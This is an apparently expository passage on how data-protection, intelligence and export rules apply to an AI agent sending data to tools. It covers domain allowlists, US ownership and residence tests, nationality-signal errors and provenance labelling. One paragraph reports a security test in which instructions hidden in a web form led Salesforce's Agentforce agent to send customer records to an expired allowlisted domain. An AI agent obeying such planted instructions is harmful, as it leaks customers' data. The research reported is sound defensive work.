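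Intelligence laws reach further than criminal warrants. Richard explains that Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets the authorities collect foreigners' data from American providers without a warrant, even when the data is on servers abroad. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges companies to assist the intelligence services, which may work inside and outside the country. Richard also lists India's data protection act of 2023, which requires those who hold personal data to give it to the state for purposes such as security and public order. The Munich firm's translation tool uses a supplier in India, so the firm has to consider Indian law as well as US law.

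### The case for European servers with an American owner

American providers argue that a legal power to demand data rarely leads to anyone obtaining the data. Their executives made this case under oath before the French National Assembly in May 2026, at a hearing chaired by Philippe Latombe, the deputy who is challenging the EU-US Data Privacy Framework in court.

Customers' first protection against American demands for their data is the contract. Microsoft promises to challenge every such demand in court and forwards each one to the customer concerned. Its French president, Corine de Bilbao, reported that the company had won a challenge to a FISA order in a US federal court. American judges can also weigh another country's interests against those of the United States, under a principle called comity. But the CLOUD Act's procedure for raising a conflict of laws applies only if the other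 country has signed an agreement with the United States under the Act. Britain and Australia have done so but France has not, so a provider that invokes French law has to rely on older and less predictable case law.

Microsoft and Amazon report few disclosures of customer data from outside the United States. De Bilbao testified that Microsoft had never disclosed data from a European public administration and had one case involving a private company in the previous three years. Amazon's representative said his company had made no such disclosures for businesses or governments outside the United States, even under secret orders. Latombe doubted that a company could publish an exact count of secret orders, after Google's representative told him that US law allowed only a range for FISA requests, such as 0 to 500. The low figures are plausible, but outsiders cannot check the number of secret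 orders, which matters most.

Encryption offers protection that does not depend on a judge. If the customer encrypts a file and keeps the key on its own equipment, or with another company, the cloud provider can hand over only unreadable text. Amazon lets customers leave their keys with companies such as Thales, the French defence group. According to Richard, ANSSI objects that most customers keep their keys in the cloud as well. AI tools create a more basic difficulty, because a translation tool, unlike a storage service, has to read the text it works on. Unless the tool runs in an isolated area of the chip that its operator can't inspect, the operator can read the customer's letter, and a court can order the operator to produce whatever it has kept.

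A year earlier, a French Senate committee investigating public procurement had asked the legal question directly. The witnesses on 10 June 2025 were Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, and Pierre Lagarde, its technical director for the public sector, according to the Senate's *Convocation* (2025). The question concerned data that Microsoft receives through UGAP, the central purchasing body for schools, town halls and other public bodies, according to heise online's *Not sovereign*.

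The French Senate's *Urgent action required to avoid going off the rails*, the official summary of the inquiry, reports that the committee asked Carniaux to guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to foreign authorities without the French authorities' consent. He answered, "No, I cannot guarantee that." PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access* points out that this includes data in EU data centres. Carniaux described the law correctly, and any honest witness from a company under US jurisdiction would have had to give the same answer. His answer is not evidence that Microsoft had handed over any data.

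The witnesses in 2026 were less direct. Cyrielle Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, asked whether they would have to hand over French data once a judge had upheld the demand. De Bilbao called the possibility practically nil and offered a written reply. Amazon's representative called the question hypothetical, and Google's said that his company complies with judges in every country where it operates. Because none of them plainly said no, Chatelain concluded that the answer was yes.

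Most customers have to decide how much to pay to remove a small risk. The Senate inquiry wanted every public cloud contract to exclude foreign laws that apply abroad. In December 2025 the law committee limited the resulting bill to sensitive data, exempted towns with fewer than 30,000 people and delayed it until 2030. ANSSI had advised that foreign powers are not equally interested in all public data. Certified services cost 25–40% more than the same provider's ordinary ones. A company that bars its agent from every US-owned tool, whatever the data, faces the same trade-off and chooses the expensive option.

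In some newer services, one company controls the service and another supplies the technology. Thales controls S3NS, which runs Google's cloud software, and Google has an observer's seat on its board with no vote or veto. ANSSI certified S3NS in December 2025. A check of ownership places S3NS in France and a check of the software's brand places it in the United States, but the reach of an American order would depend on whether Google can obtain the data. The Senate inquiry objected to this kind of arrangement because an American supplier could cut off the technology.

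### What a domain name shows

An agent's software has access to the domain name of every tool it calls, so companies often base their rules on domain names. Some infer a country from the domain's ending, and others keep an allowlist of domains to which the agent may send data.

Many country-code domain endings do not indicate where a recipient is. The ending .ai belongs to Anguilla, a British territory in the Caribbean, and .io to the British Indian Ocean Territory, which has a military base and no permanent population. Anyone can register a name under either. Software that inferred location from the ending would wrongly place Anthropic's claude.ai in Anguilla.

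The .eu ending has eligibility rules, but they cover the registrant and don't mention the server. EU citizens can register a name wherever they live. Residents of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway can too, as can companies and organisations established there. An Italian in Singapore qualifies, and so does the Dublin subsidiary of a Californian company. After Britain left the EU, the .eu registry suspended tens of thousands of names held by British registrants, wherever their servers were. A registrant can point a name at a server in any country, and switch it to another within minutes, without telling the registry.

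An allowlist removes the need to guess from domain endings, because someone has at least looked at each domain. But the owner of an approved domain can change. In 2025, researchers at the security company Noma found an expired domain on the list of trusted addresses for Agentforce, Salesforce's agent product, and bought it for $5. In their test, instructions hidden in a web form led the agent to send customer records to that domain.

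### How a permitted domain leads elsewhere

Data sent to a permitted domain can end up with other companies in other countries, even if the list is up to date and the tool works as described. For example, the Munich firm might let its agent send files to the translation tool's .eu address and to the storage service the tool uses for large documents.

1. **The server redirects the call.** A web server can reply that the client should try another address. With the reply codes 307 and 308, the client repeats the whole request, including the customer's file, at the new address, which can be under any domain. Many software libraries do this automatically. A filter that checked only the original address would let it happen.
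2. **A delivery network answers.** If the .eu name points to a content delivery network, the network's machine usually decrypts the request before passing it on. Two companies have now handled the file, and the agent's log contains one domain. The site's security certificate rarely helps, since most certificates prove only that the holder controls the name.
3. **The file goes to a shared storage domain.** All customers of Google's cloud storage can receive files at storage.googleapis.com, and only the rest of the address identifies the customer. If the allowlist contains that domain, the agent can upload a passport scan to a stranger's account as easily as to the tool's. Amazon's storage addresses often include a region, such as "eu-central-1" for Frankfurt. That is good evidence of where the file will be stored, but none about who rents the space.
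4. **The tool sends the text to its supplier.** The translation company opens its own connection to India. The agent's software takes no part in this and has nothing to inspect.

The firm can close the first gap by refusing redirects or checking each new address, and the third by approving individual storage accounts instead of the whole domain. Checks on the agent's outgoing traffic can't close the other two.

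The tests can produce different results for the same tool. Suppose its American owner works through a subsidiary in Dublin, which registered the .eu name and signs the customer contracts. A delivery network answers calls from a machine in Frankfurt, and the supplier in India reviews some of the translations.

| Test of the translation tool | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Domain ending | EU | The Dublin subsidiary is eligible for a .eu name |
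| Domain allowlist | Permitted | The name matches, whoever receives the file later |
| IP address lookup | Germany | The delivery network's machine answers |
| Country on the contract and invoice | Ireland | The subsidiary signs and bills |
| Owner | United States | The parent controls the subsidiary |
| Supplier list | India | The supplier's staff read some of the text |
| States that can order disclosure | Probably Ireland, Germany, the US and India | Each has power over a company or machine that handles the file |

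The answer the firm needs depends on the rule it is applying. Under the EU's transfer test, the Irish contract and the Indian supplier matter because the transfer takes place when the Irish company passes the text to India. If a client's contract forbade any recipient under US jurisdiction, only the ownership check and the assessment based on it would rule out the tool. Someone who checked only the domain ending would clear the file under both rules.

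### Evidence that names the recipient

**Supplier lists.** Under the GDPR, a processor needs the customer's authorisation to bring in another processor, so large providers publish lists of their "subprocessors", usually with each company's name, task and country. The EDPB advised in October 2024 that controllers should have the identity of every processor in the chain readily available. Of the evidence so far, only such a list would let the Munich firm find out about India without asking. The list shows that the provider has named a supplier, but not whether a particular file goes to that supplier, who owns the supplier, or whether its staff log in from a third country. It also omits recipients that use the data for their own purposes, because they are not processors.

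Supplier lists also change. Under a general authorisation, the provider must tell the customer before using a new supplier so that the customer can object. The notice normally goes to a person's inbox, so an agent that calls the tool the next morning won't account for the change unless someone has updated its rules.

A contract identifies the legal entity that receives the data, which no domain or IP address does reliably. The EU's standard contractual clauses also require a foreign importer to notify the exporter of government demands where the law allows, and to challenge them if it has reasonable grounds. The customer then has a claim against a provider that breaks these terms. But a contract can't bind a foreign government, which is why Carniaux could promise to resist demands but could offer no guarantee. Contracts often don't name the provider's ultimate owner. The customer can look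 for it in company registers, or in the annual reports of companies listed in the US, which name their significant subsidiaries.

Since 12 September 2025, the European Union's Data Act has required cloud providers to state on their websites which jurisdiction the infrastructure behind each service is subject to. They must keep this information up to date and give the web address in their contracts. They must also describe in general terms how they prevent foreign governments from accessing non-personal data in ways that conflict with EU law. The Polish cloud company Oktawave publishes both disclosures on its *Information on the Data Act* page, along with its rules on switching provider.

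The EU Data Act requires providers of "data processing services", broadly cloud computing, to state on their websites which jurisdiction their infrastructure is subject to. This is the closest EU law comes to a published answer about jurisdiction, but the duty doesn't cover the jurisdiction of the company or its owner. A US-owned provider with servers in Frankfurt could arguably write "Germany" and be correct, while remaining subject to the US CLOUD Act. The Data Act also prescribes no machine-readable format, so an agent would have to interpret a web page, and it is open to argument whether a small translation tool counts as a data processing service.

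The Act's protection against foreign orders covers only non-personal data, so it doesn't apply to the customer's passport number. For non-personal data, a provider may comply with a foreign order only if it rests on an international agreement or, failing that, if the order is reasoned, proportionate and specific, and a court in the foreign country can review the provider's objection and take account of interests that EU law protects. *FAQ Data Act* (2026), the European Commission's guidance, confirms that the GDPR continues to apply in full to personal data. Article 48 of the GDPR likewise refuses recognition to foreign orders without an international agreement, but it leaves the GDPR's other grounds for transfer available.

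Enforcement has started slowly. The February 2026 survey *Data Act across the EU* found that Latvia had not yet designated a supervisory authority and that Germany's regulator was still a proposal. A provider that published a wrong or outdated jurisdiction that winter had little reason to expect anyone to check it.

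## Telling a person's nationality, residence or ownership

The disclosures required by the Data Act don't include who owns a provider, but ownership decides the outcome under several other laws. Some laws also depend on easily confused facts about individuals.

- **Citizenship** is a person's legal membership of a state. She can be a citizen of two states at once and remain one for decades after moving away.
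- **Residence** is where she lives. "Permanent residence" usually means something narrower, an immigration status that lets a foreigner stay indefinitely.
- **Presence** is where she is now.
- **Ownership** applies to companies and concerns who holds the shares, often through other companies.

The GDPR ignores the nationality of a Chinese citizen who has lived in Munich for ten years. The US Treasury Department's rules on American investment in Chinese technology class her as a *person of a country of concern* because she is a citizen of China and neither a citizen nor a permanent resident of the United States. Her status under the US Justice Department's rule on sensitive data depends on where she lives and whom she works for, not on her citizenship. If she spends a weekend in New York, that rule classes her as a "U.S. person" until she leaves.

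| Rule | Test for people | Test for companies |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, whose data it protects | Anyone whose data an EU-based firm handles, and people in the EU whom a foreign firm targets | Does not protect companies' data |
| US data security rule, whose data it protects | US citizenship, permanent residence, refugee or asylum status, or presence in the US | Does not protect companies' data |
| US data security rule, who may not freely receive data | Main residence in a listed country, or an employer linked to one | Place of incorporation, main place of business, or 50% ownership |
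| US rule on investment in Chinese technology, who counts as Chinese | Citizenship or permanent residence | Headquarters, incorporation or main place of business, among other tests |
| US sanctions on Cuba, who must obey them | US citizenship, residence or presence | US incorporation, or US ownership or control |

Rules from the same government can treat the same subsidiary differently. *Person subject to the jurisdiction of the United States* (1985), the definition that the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, uses for Cuba, includes a Spanish company owned by an American firm. The data security rule treats that company as foreign, whoever owns it.

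### The US data security rule

The Justice Department's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) is a rule meant to stop China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from obtaining large amounts of Americans' sensitive data through ordinary business deals. It is Part 202 of Title 28 of the Code of Federal Regulations and took effect on 8 April 2025. The department's programme page, *Data Security*, describes the result as "effectively export controls".

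The rule restricts deals between a U.S. person and a "covered person", which means any of the following:

- a foreign company formed under a listed country's laws, or with its main place of business there
- a foreign company in which listed governments or other covered persons together own at least 50%
- a foreign individual who lives mainly in a listed country
- a foreign individual who works, as an employee or contractor, for a listed government or a covered company
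- anyone the Attorney General has designated by name

Only the last category can include people in the United States or American companies. A Delaware subsidiary of a Chinese group is a U.S. person, but the group's New York branch is not, because a branch is legally part of its parent.

One company that commented on the draft imagined a Japanese national who owns a company in China. That company owns at least half of an Australian company, which hires a Canadian contractor. The commenter thought the contractor's link to China was too weak to matter. The Justice Department replied that the Canadian was a covered person and that the example illustrated the risk well.

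A U.S. person may not sell or license bulk data to a covered person, or make any deal that gives a covered person bulk human genetic data or samples from which it could be derived. Other vendor, employment and investment agreements may go ahead if the U.S. person follows security requirements that prevent the covered person from seeing identifiable, readable data. The Justice Department's *Data Security Program* (2025), a set of official answers to common questions, acknowledges that these requirements amount to a ban if the service can't work without such data. A translation tool is probably such a service, because it has to read the text.

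"Bulk" has a number for each type of data.

| Type of data | Applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 U.S. persons |
| Other large-scale biological data, such as a person's full set of proteins | 1,000 U.S. persons |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face or voice prints | 1,000 U.S. persons |
| Location to within 1,000 metres | 1,000 U.S. devices |
| Health data | 10,000 U.S. persons |
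| Financial data | 10,000 U.S. persons |
| Linked personal identifiers, such as a name with a passport number | 100,000 U.S. persons |
| A mixture of types | The lowest number that applies to any of them |

The count covers the previous 12 months and adds up all deals between the same two parties. Encrypted and anonymised data count too. No minimum applies to data about certain government sites, or to data that the seller markets as being about government staff.

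As with China's export thresholds, an agent can't apply these numbers by looking at one tool call. If a US clinic's agent sends letters from 41 new patients each working day to a translation company that is a covered person, the clinic passes 10,000 patients after about 244 working days. Blocking the tool from the first day would stop months of calls that the rule permits, though that may be sensible for a clinic that expects to reach the threshold.

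The data security rule makes no exception for data sent abroad with the patients' permission, unlike a 2024 American law on data brokers, which makes one when a person asks for her own data to go abroad. Under the rule, a user's instruction to an agent to send the data is therefore not a defence by itself.

The data a company collects to check location is regulated too. An IP address linked to a name and an email address counts as a linked personal identifier, so the rule could apply if an agent's maker shares a log of users' connections with a covered security contractor.

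In one of the rule's examples, a US subsidiary of a company in a listed country trains a chatbot on Americans' health data, and the chatbot can repeat some of the data when asked. If the subsidiary sells subscriptions to its parent and knows or should know that the chatbot can do this, the sale is a prohibited transfer even though the contract never mentions data.

### The 50% test

To apply the ownership test, software has to start with the ultimate owners and work down. A foreign company is covered when its covered owners together hold at least 50% of it. Its whole stake in the next company down then counts toward that company's 50%.

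Suppose a company in Singapore runs a translation tool.

1. A Shanghai company owns 50% of a Dutch holding company, so the Dutch company is covered.
2. A Chinese citizen who lives in Shanghai owns all of a Cayman Islands company, so the Cayman company is covered.
3. The Dutch company owns 30% of the Singapore company and the Cayman company owns 20%. Together that is 50%, so the Singapore company is covered.

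A program that multiplied the percentages instead would calculate a Chinese interest of 0.5 × 30% + 20% = 35% and clear the tool. The answer can also change when nothing changes at the Singapore company. If the Shanghai company sold one share of the Dutch company, the Dutch stake would no longer count, and the total would fall to 20%. If the man in Shanghai settled in Lisbon and had no covered employer, his 20% would stop counting.

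The ownership test doesn't consider control, so a Chinese investor with 49% of the shares and the right to appoint the board would not make a foreign company covered. The Justice Department kept the 50% line because it wanted an objective test that companies already knew from sanctions law. The department assesses control itself and designates companies by name where it finds a risk. If an executive who lives in Shanghai signs a contract for an uncovered company, the department treats the deal as one with a covered person. An agent that accepts a tool's standard terms online won't know who signs for the other side.

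Company registers show only part of the ownership chain. Many list just the immediate shareholders, which in this case are Dutch and Cayman companies. EU countries also keep registers of "beneficial owners", the individuals behind a company, but these generally list only people who hold more than 25%, so the man with 20% would not appear. In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the rule that opened these registers to the general public. A company that commented on the American rule pointed out that China's internet regulator had ordered databases of Chinese company ownership closed to foreign users. The department answered that firms already had to trace owners under sanctions law. They do, but that duty doesn't give them access to the databases.

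A U.S. person violates the rule only if they knew or reasonably should have known the facts, and what is reasonable depends on the company's size and sophistication and on the data involved. A U.S. company also generally need not investigate whom its foreign vendors hire. For example, it may store genetic data with a foreign cloud company that is not covered, even if that company employs database staff who live in a listed country, unless someone arranged the contract to evade the rule. EU transfer law is stricter on this point because its requirements apply to each later recipient of the data.

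### Enforcement so far

Until 8 July 2025, the department held back from civil enforcement against companies trying in good faith to comply. Audit and due diligence duties took effect on 6 October 2025. At the end of the year, LexBlog (2025) reported that the department had not yet published an enforcement action. In August 2026 the lawyers Anderson, Lim and Haylamaz (2026), in *Act before the notice arrives*, were still urging companies to prepare.

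Pressure may now increase, because companies with restricted deals had to finish their first annual audit by October 2026, according to Paul Hastings' *The Approaching Audit and Certification Deadlines Under the Bulk Data Transfer Rule*. The department can demand the audit reports and use them as evidence. Its September 2025 guidance puts the maximum civil penalty at $368,136 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater, and a deliberate violation can lead to prison.

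The political case for the rule remains strong in Washington. Licata (2026), in *Closing the Front Door*, argues that adversaries can buy American troops' location data on the open market and that privacy laws can't prevent this. That argument supports the limits on selling data better than it supports screening everyone who might read a patient's letter.

### Testing the usual signals

The department doesn't prescribe a way to screen people or companies. It publishes a list of covered persons, but the list is complete only for those it has designated by name. For an individual, a system that followed the rule could ask its questions in this order:

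1. Is she on the list as a designated person? If so, she is covered, wherever she is.
2. Is she in the United States now? If so, she is a U.S. person, and the questions end.
3. Does she live mainly in a listed country, or work for its government or a covered company? If neither, she is not covered.
4. Is she a US citizen, national, permanent resident, refugee or asylee? If so, she is a U.S. person. If not, she is covered.

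Only the fourth question needs proof of citizenship or immigration status, and few people reach it. But most software infers nationality from whatever is already in the account instead of asking these questions. The table applies the common signals to three people.

| Signal | US-Iranian dual national in Los Angeles, visits Tehran each spring | Russian citizen who moved to Lisbon four years ago, works for a Portuguese firm | German engineer who lives in Shanghai |
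|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Iranian | Russian | German |
| Language of messages | Persian and English | Russian | German |
| Phone prefix | +1 | +7, kept for an old bank account | +49 |
| Billing country | United States | Portugal | Germany |
| IP history | US, with Iran each spring | Portugal, and Russia before the move | Germany, through the company's VPN |
| **Answer under the rule** | **U.S. person** | **Not covered** | **Covered** |

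A filter that flags any link to a listed country wrongly blocks the first two people and wrongly clears the third. Requiring several signals to agree doesn't help with the engineer, because all five of her signals point to Germany. Correct data wouldn't help either if the system checked citizenship, because her passport is German and the rule depends on where she lives.

The individual signals are also less reliable than they seem. Russia shares the +7 phone prefix with Kazakhstan, and the United States shares +1 with Canada and much of the Caribbean. Most people who write in Spanish have no connection with Cuba or Venezuela. Name matching is useful mainly for checking against a list of particular people, and even then the Justice Department tells companies to check for "false hits" by comparing the spelling and the location.

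Two US export laws can treat the same dual national differently. Suppose an engineer was born an Iranian citizen, later became Canadian, and has no US status. The rules on commercial goods with possible military uses consider only his most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so sharing controlled technology with him counts as an export to Canada. The rules on weapons consider every citizenship he has ever held, so the same act counts as an export to Iran as well. A single "nationality" field in his file is therefore not enough to apply both sets of rules.

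### Ownership limits on AI models and chips

AI companies have added ownership tests of their own. OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China and other unsupported countries in July 2024, which is a test of location. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies controlled by owners in unsupported places such as China, wherever the companies operate. The ban covers any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in those places.

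Anthropic's ownership test differs from the Justice Department's in ways that a program would have to account for. A Singapore company that is exactly half Chinese-owned meets the department's 50% test but not Anthropic's numerical one, although Anthropic could still find that the company is under Chinese control. The department treats a Delaware subsidiary of a Beijing company as a U.S. person, but Anthropic excludes it as a customer. An agent that runs on Claude and serves other businesses may therefore have to apply both tests to the same client.

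A provider learns little about a customer's ownership from an email address and a card. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. Terms of service that bar customers based on ownership give a provider a reason to close such accounts once it finds them, but do little to identify the owner at sign-up.

The US government has since turned to computing power that companies rent remotely. Chinese AI developers could rent time on advanced Nvidia chips in data centres elsewhere instead of importing them. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department released a rule to close this gap (Dille, 2026, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*). The law firm Morrison Foerster explains that the rule, in effect since 19 November, requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant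 computing power to Chinese companies.

When a data centre rents out its chips, the chips stay where they are, so any nationality test has to be applied to the data centre's customers. The American chip rules of October 2023 already included a test of whether a buyer's ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, which is different from a test of 50% ownership. A data centre in Malaysia might rent machines to a Singapore company that pays with a Singapore card. Neither the card nor the company's IP address would reveal a parent in Hangzhou, and a reseller between the data centre and the company would hide the company as well.

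### Slack, GitHub and General Motors

On 20 December 2018 the workplace chat company Slack closed accounts that it linked to countries under US embargo. Many belonged to people of Iranian origin who lived in Canada, the United States or Europe and had once opened Slack while visiting Iran. Some users accused the company of ethnic profiling. Slack replied that it used only IP addresses and had no information about its users' nationality or ethnicity.

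That was probably true, but it didn't protect the people affected. The test had treated a record of being in Iran as evidence of living there, and the people most likely to have visited were those with family there. Slack apologised, restored most of the accounts and changed the test. It would refuse connections from an embargoed country but let users back in when they left. The new test suited a rule about where a service is delivered, and it didn't require Slack to guess who the user was.

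In July 2019 the code-hosting company GitHub restricted private projects and paid accounts for users in Iran, Syria, Crimea, Cuba and North Korea. GitHub said it acted on location and residence, not nationality, but some Iranians living elsewhere reported losing access too. Its policy warned that travel to these places could affect an account, and allowed anyone flagged in error to appeal by supplying information to verify their status. Users who were wrongly flagged therefore had to give GitHub more personal data to regain access. In January 2021 GitHub obtained a US licence to serve developers in Iran, which ended most of the Iranian cases by changing the rule rather than improving the test.

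American export law lets any US citizen, national, permanent resident, refugee or asylee work with controlled technology without a licence. General Motors combined its check for this with the right-to-work check that every US employer makes, and required newly hired permanent residents to show an unexpired foreign passport. In April 2023 it agreed to pay $365,000 to settle with the Justice Department, which had concluded that the practice discriminated against permanent residents.

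The passport showed that a new employee had a foreign nationality, but the legal test was only whether the employee had one of the protected statuses, and permanent residence was enough. General Motors collected more documents than Slack had, yet still put an unlawful burden on people whom the export rules treated the same as citizens.

### Crude tests discriminate, exact ones collect

The data security rule encourages companies to replace guesses with documents. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, companies with restricted deals must be able to log each party's ownership, citizenship or primary residence, among other records. But the Justice Department, which asks for those records, also fined General Motors, and it insists that the definition of a covered person "follows risk, not race, nationality, or ethnicity". An employer who used the rule as a reason to check only staff with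 Chinese names would be breaking a different American law.

European data protection law limits both collecting identity documents and guessing from other data. The GDPR requires organisations to collect no more personal data than their purpose needs, so a passport scan is hard to justify as a way to learn someone's country of residence, particularly as many passports don't state where the holder lives. Guessing from a name or language is a problem because the GDPR prohibits using data that reveal racial or ethnic origin unless an exception applies. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that the GDPR's protection for sensitive data extends to sensitive facts that someone could deduce from other data. Nationality is not on the GDPR's list of sensitive data, so recording that a customer is an Iranian citizen may be easier to justify than using software to guess that they are Iranian.

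EU discrimination law gives companies some room to use birthplace as a signal. In 2017 the Court of Justice considered a Danish lender that had asked a customer, a Danish citizen, for extra identification because his driving licence gave Bosnia as his place of birth. The court held that this was not ethnic discrimination, because country of birth alone doesn't establish ethnic origin. The ruling concerned only that criterion. Software usually combines weak signals, and a score based on birthplace, name and language would come much closer to identifying ethnic origin.

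Language models make it easier to guess a person's nationality or residence. In 2023, researchers at ETH Zurich asked GPT-4 to infer personal attributes such as location, place of birth and income from people's Reddit comments. Its first guess was right about 85% of the time. An agent told "don't share this with anyone in a listed country" could make a similar inference from a recipient's name and spelling, even if none of its code mentions ethnicity. The company would then face the legal problems the inference creates, with no record that the agent had made it.

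### Certified attributes

A better alternative is for someone who already knows the fact, such as a registration office, to certify it, so that the service never sees the rest of the person's papers. The EU is building digital identity wallets that support this, and member states are due to offer them by the end of 2026. The usual method, selective disclosure, works as follows:

1. The registration office takes each fact about the person, adds a random number and computes a fingerprint of the two together. Nobody can work back from the fingerprint to the fact.
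2. The office signs the list of fingerprints and gives her the signed list, the facts and the random numbers.
3. When a service asks where she lives, her phone sends the signed list, the one fact "Portugal" and its random number. The phone also uses a secret key to show that the list belongs to it.
4. The service recomputes the fingerprint, finds it on the list and checks the office's signature.

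The service receives her country of residence but not her name, birthplace or nationality. Even "Portugal" is more than the American rule requires, since the rule depends only on whether she lives in one of six countries. An office could certify a yes or no to that question, as some schemes already do for whether a person is over 18. The method also works through an agent, because a tool can check the office's signature without relying on the company that runs the agent.

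This would solve most of the problem for the Russian emigrant in Lisbon, provided that her wallet includes her country of residence. The EU's basic set of identity data makes nationality compulsory and country of residence optional. A service that relied only on the compulsory data would see that she is Russian and could block her for her nationality, which the rule doesn't use.

Other facts are harder to certify. A person's location changes whenever they travel, and no office keeps a public record of who works for a covered company. People without a wallet, who are likely to include many recent migrants, would still be checked by passport or guesswork. A service that made certificates compulsory would therefore be hardest on the people the crude tests already treat worst.

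For companies, the nearest equivalent is the Legal Entity Identifier, a code that many firms need for financial trading. Its free public database names a company's parent, meaning the firm whose consolidated accounts include that company. The Singapore company would probably show no parent, because neither the Dutch 30% stake nor the Cayman 20% stake would normally lead to consolidated accounts. For the American test, a certificate would have to state the result of the whole calculation and the date.

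The Justice Department has ruled out issuing such certificates itself, and it won't publish a list of safe companies. Other organizations could issue them, and the department accepts that relying on a foreign party's certification, with supporting documents, may be reasonable in some circumstances. It declined to promise that this would always be enough. A US company whose agent accepts certificates would still have to decide whose signature to trust, and how old a statement about a company's owners can be before the agent has to ask for a new one.

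## Tracing where data came from

A certificate can establish where a person lives, but an agent also has to work out which rules apply to the records it handles. Many of those rules depend on where the data came from, and not all of them define origin the same way.

Suppose a customer of the Munich travel firm tells the front desk at the Japanese inn that she has hurt her knee. The inn emails the firm about the injury and suggests moving her to a ground-floor room. The firm's agent reads the email from a mail server in Ireland.

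| Meaning of "origin" | Answer for the email | A rule that uses this meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Where someone collected the data | Japan | China's duty on some organisations to store at home the personal information they collect there |
| Home or legal status of the person described | Germany | The US data security rule, which protects data about U.S. persons |
| Law under which someone first held the data | Japanese law | EU limits on onward transfers, which follow exported data to the importer |
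| System that last supplied the data | Ireland | EU transfer rules for a processor that returns records to a client abroad |

The GDPR covers what the firm does with the email whichever answer is used, because the firm operates from Munich. But the agent's software normally has only the last answer, the location of the server it called. If it labels everything from the Irish server "EU", the label happens to suit this email. The same label would wrongly restrict an American client's records on that server and hide any conditions attached to a customer list that the firm's partner in Shanghai had exported.

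### How an agent loses the source

Once an agent has combined records in its working text, whether software can trace a piece of data to its source depends on what the model did with it. If the model copied a passport number into a tool call, a text search can match it to the customer's file. If it translated an inn's email into German, the search finds nothing because the translation shares almost no text with the original. A summary such as "three guests need ground-floor rooms" may draw on three emails and a spreadsheet, so it has no single source. An inference such as "she will want a taxi from the station" appears in no record, but it still reveals health information if the model based it on a note about the customer's knee.

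Agents that run commands on a computer lose track of sources in another way. A script can read 40 customer files and print one total, so the files never enter the agent's working text. If the agent saves that total, a later session may open it with no record of which files it came from.

### When coded or derived data are still personal

The GDPR does not apply to data that no longer identify anyone, so a firm might try to avoid its transfer rules by replacing names with codes. The EU's Court of Justice considered coded data in *EDPS v SRB* on 4 September 2025.

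The case began with the failure of the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation, and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. According to Stalla-Bourdillon's *Between nuance and caution*, the SRB had filtered and grouped the comments and given them codes for audit purposes. Deloitte could not link the codes to names. Several people complained that nobody had told them about Deloitte, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, upheld their complaint.

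The Court of Justice of the EU's *Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025) sets out three findings:

- A personal opinion relates to the person who holds it, so the EDPS did not need to analyse the comments' content, purpose or effects.
- Coded data are not personal data in every case and for everyone. The coding can prevent a recipient from identifying anyone, and the data are then not personal for that recipient.
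- The SRB's duty to tell people about Deloitte depended on the SRB's own position when it collected the comments. It could identify the authors at that time, so it had to tell them, whatever Deloitte could or could not do.

The court sent the case back to the General Court. *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (Data Protection Report, 2025) points out that the second finding applies only if Deloitte cannot undo the coding.

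One file can therefore be personal data for the sender and not for the recipient. But under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft from July, replacing a customer's name with "Guest 17" would not be enough to let a travel firm's agent send her letter to most tools. When a company handles data on another's behalf, the draft's test is whether the company giving the instructions can identify the person. The Munich firm can look up Guest 17, so her letter is also personal data for the translation tool, and the transfer rules apply. Under the draft, an independent research institute that chose its own purposes would instead be judged by its own means of identifying people.

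Under the draft, if an independent recipient is reasonably likely to pass the data to someone who may be able to identify people, the data also count as personal for both of them. A contract that forbids re-identification does not have the same effect as a legal ban. If a file mixes identifiable and anonymous people, the firm has to treat the whole file as personal data unless it handles the parts separately. The EDPB took comments on the draft until 30 October, so the final text may differ.

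For summaries and inferences, the draft suggests that a firm could produce the output twice, once from all the records and once without the records of the person in question. If a conclusion about her follows only from the version that includes her records, the output depends on her data. By this test, "A guest from Munich hurt her knee this week" would depend on her data, while "Older guests often prefer the ground floor" probably would not.

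The US data security rule, by contrast, covers coded data even with the identities removed or encrypted. Suppose an American clinic wants to sell the coded diagnoses of 12,000 patients to an independent company in Shanghai that has no key. By the reasoning in *EDPS v SRB*, the file might not be personal data for the buyer. The American rule forbids the sale because it is aimed at foreign governments, which may hold other data to match against the file. The European position is closer to this than it first appears, since the EDPB lists foreign intelligence agencies among those whose means of identifying people may matter.

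### Permitted destinations and the intersection rule

The model's output does not identify the data it was based on, so software outside the model has to keep track. The usual method is information-flow control, which computer scientists developed in the 1970s to protect secrets. The software attaches a label to each item of data and works out the label of everything derived from it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version in which the label is the set of people who may read a document. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a text based on both.

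An origin label can hold permitted destinations instead of people. The tracking then works like this:

1. When the agent fetches a record, the software attaches the set of destinations that the record's rules permit. Someone has to decide these sets in advance for each source.
2. The working text gets the intersection of the sets of everything in it, meaning the destinations that appear in all of them.
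3. Whatever the model writes inherits the working text's set, whether it is a copy, a translation, a summary or an inference.
4. Before a tool call goes out, the software checks that the tool is in the set.
5. The tool's reply, and any file the agent saves, inherits the set of the text behind it, reduced further by any limits of its own.

If an output draws on *n* items with sets *D*₁ to *D*ₙ, its own set is

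*D* = *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂ ∩ … ∩ *D*ₙ.

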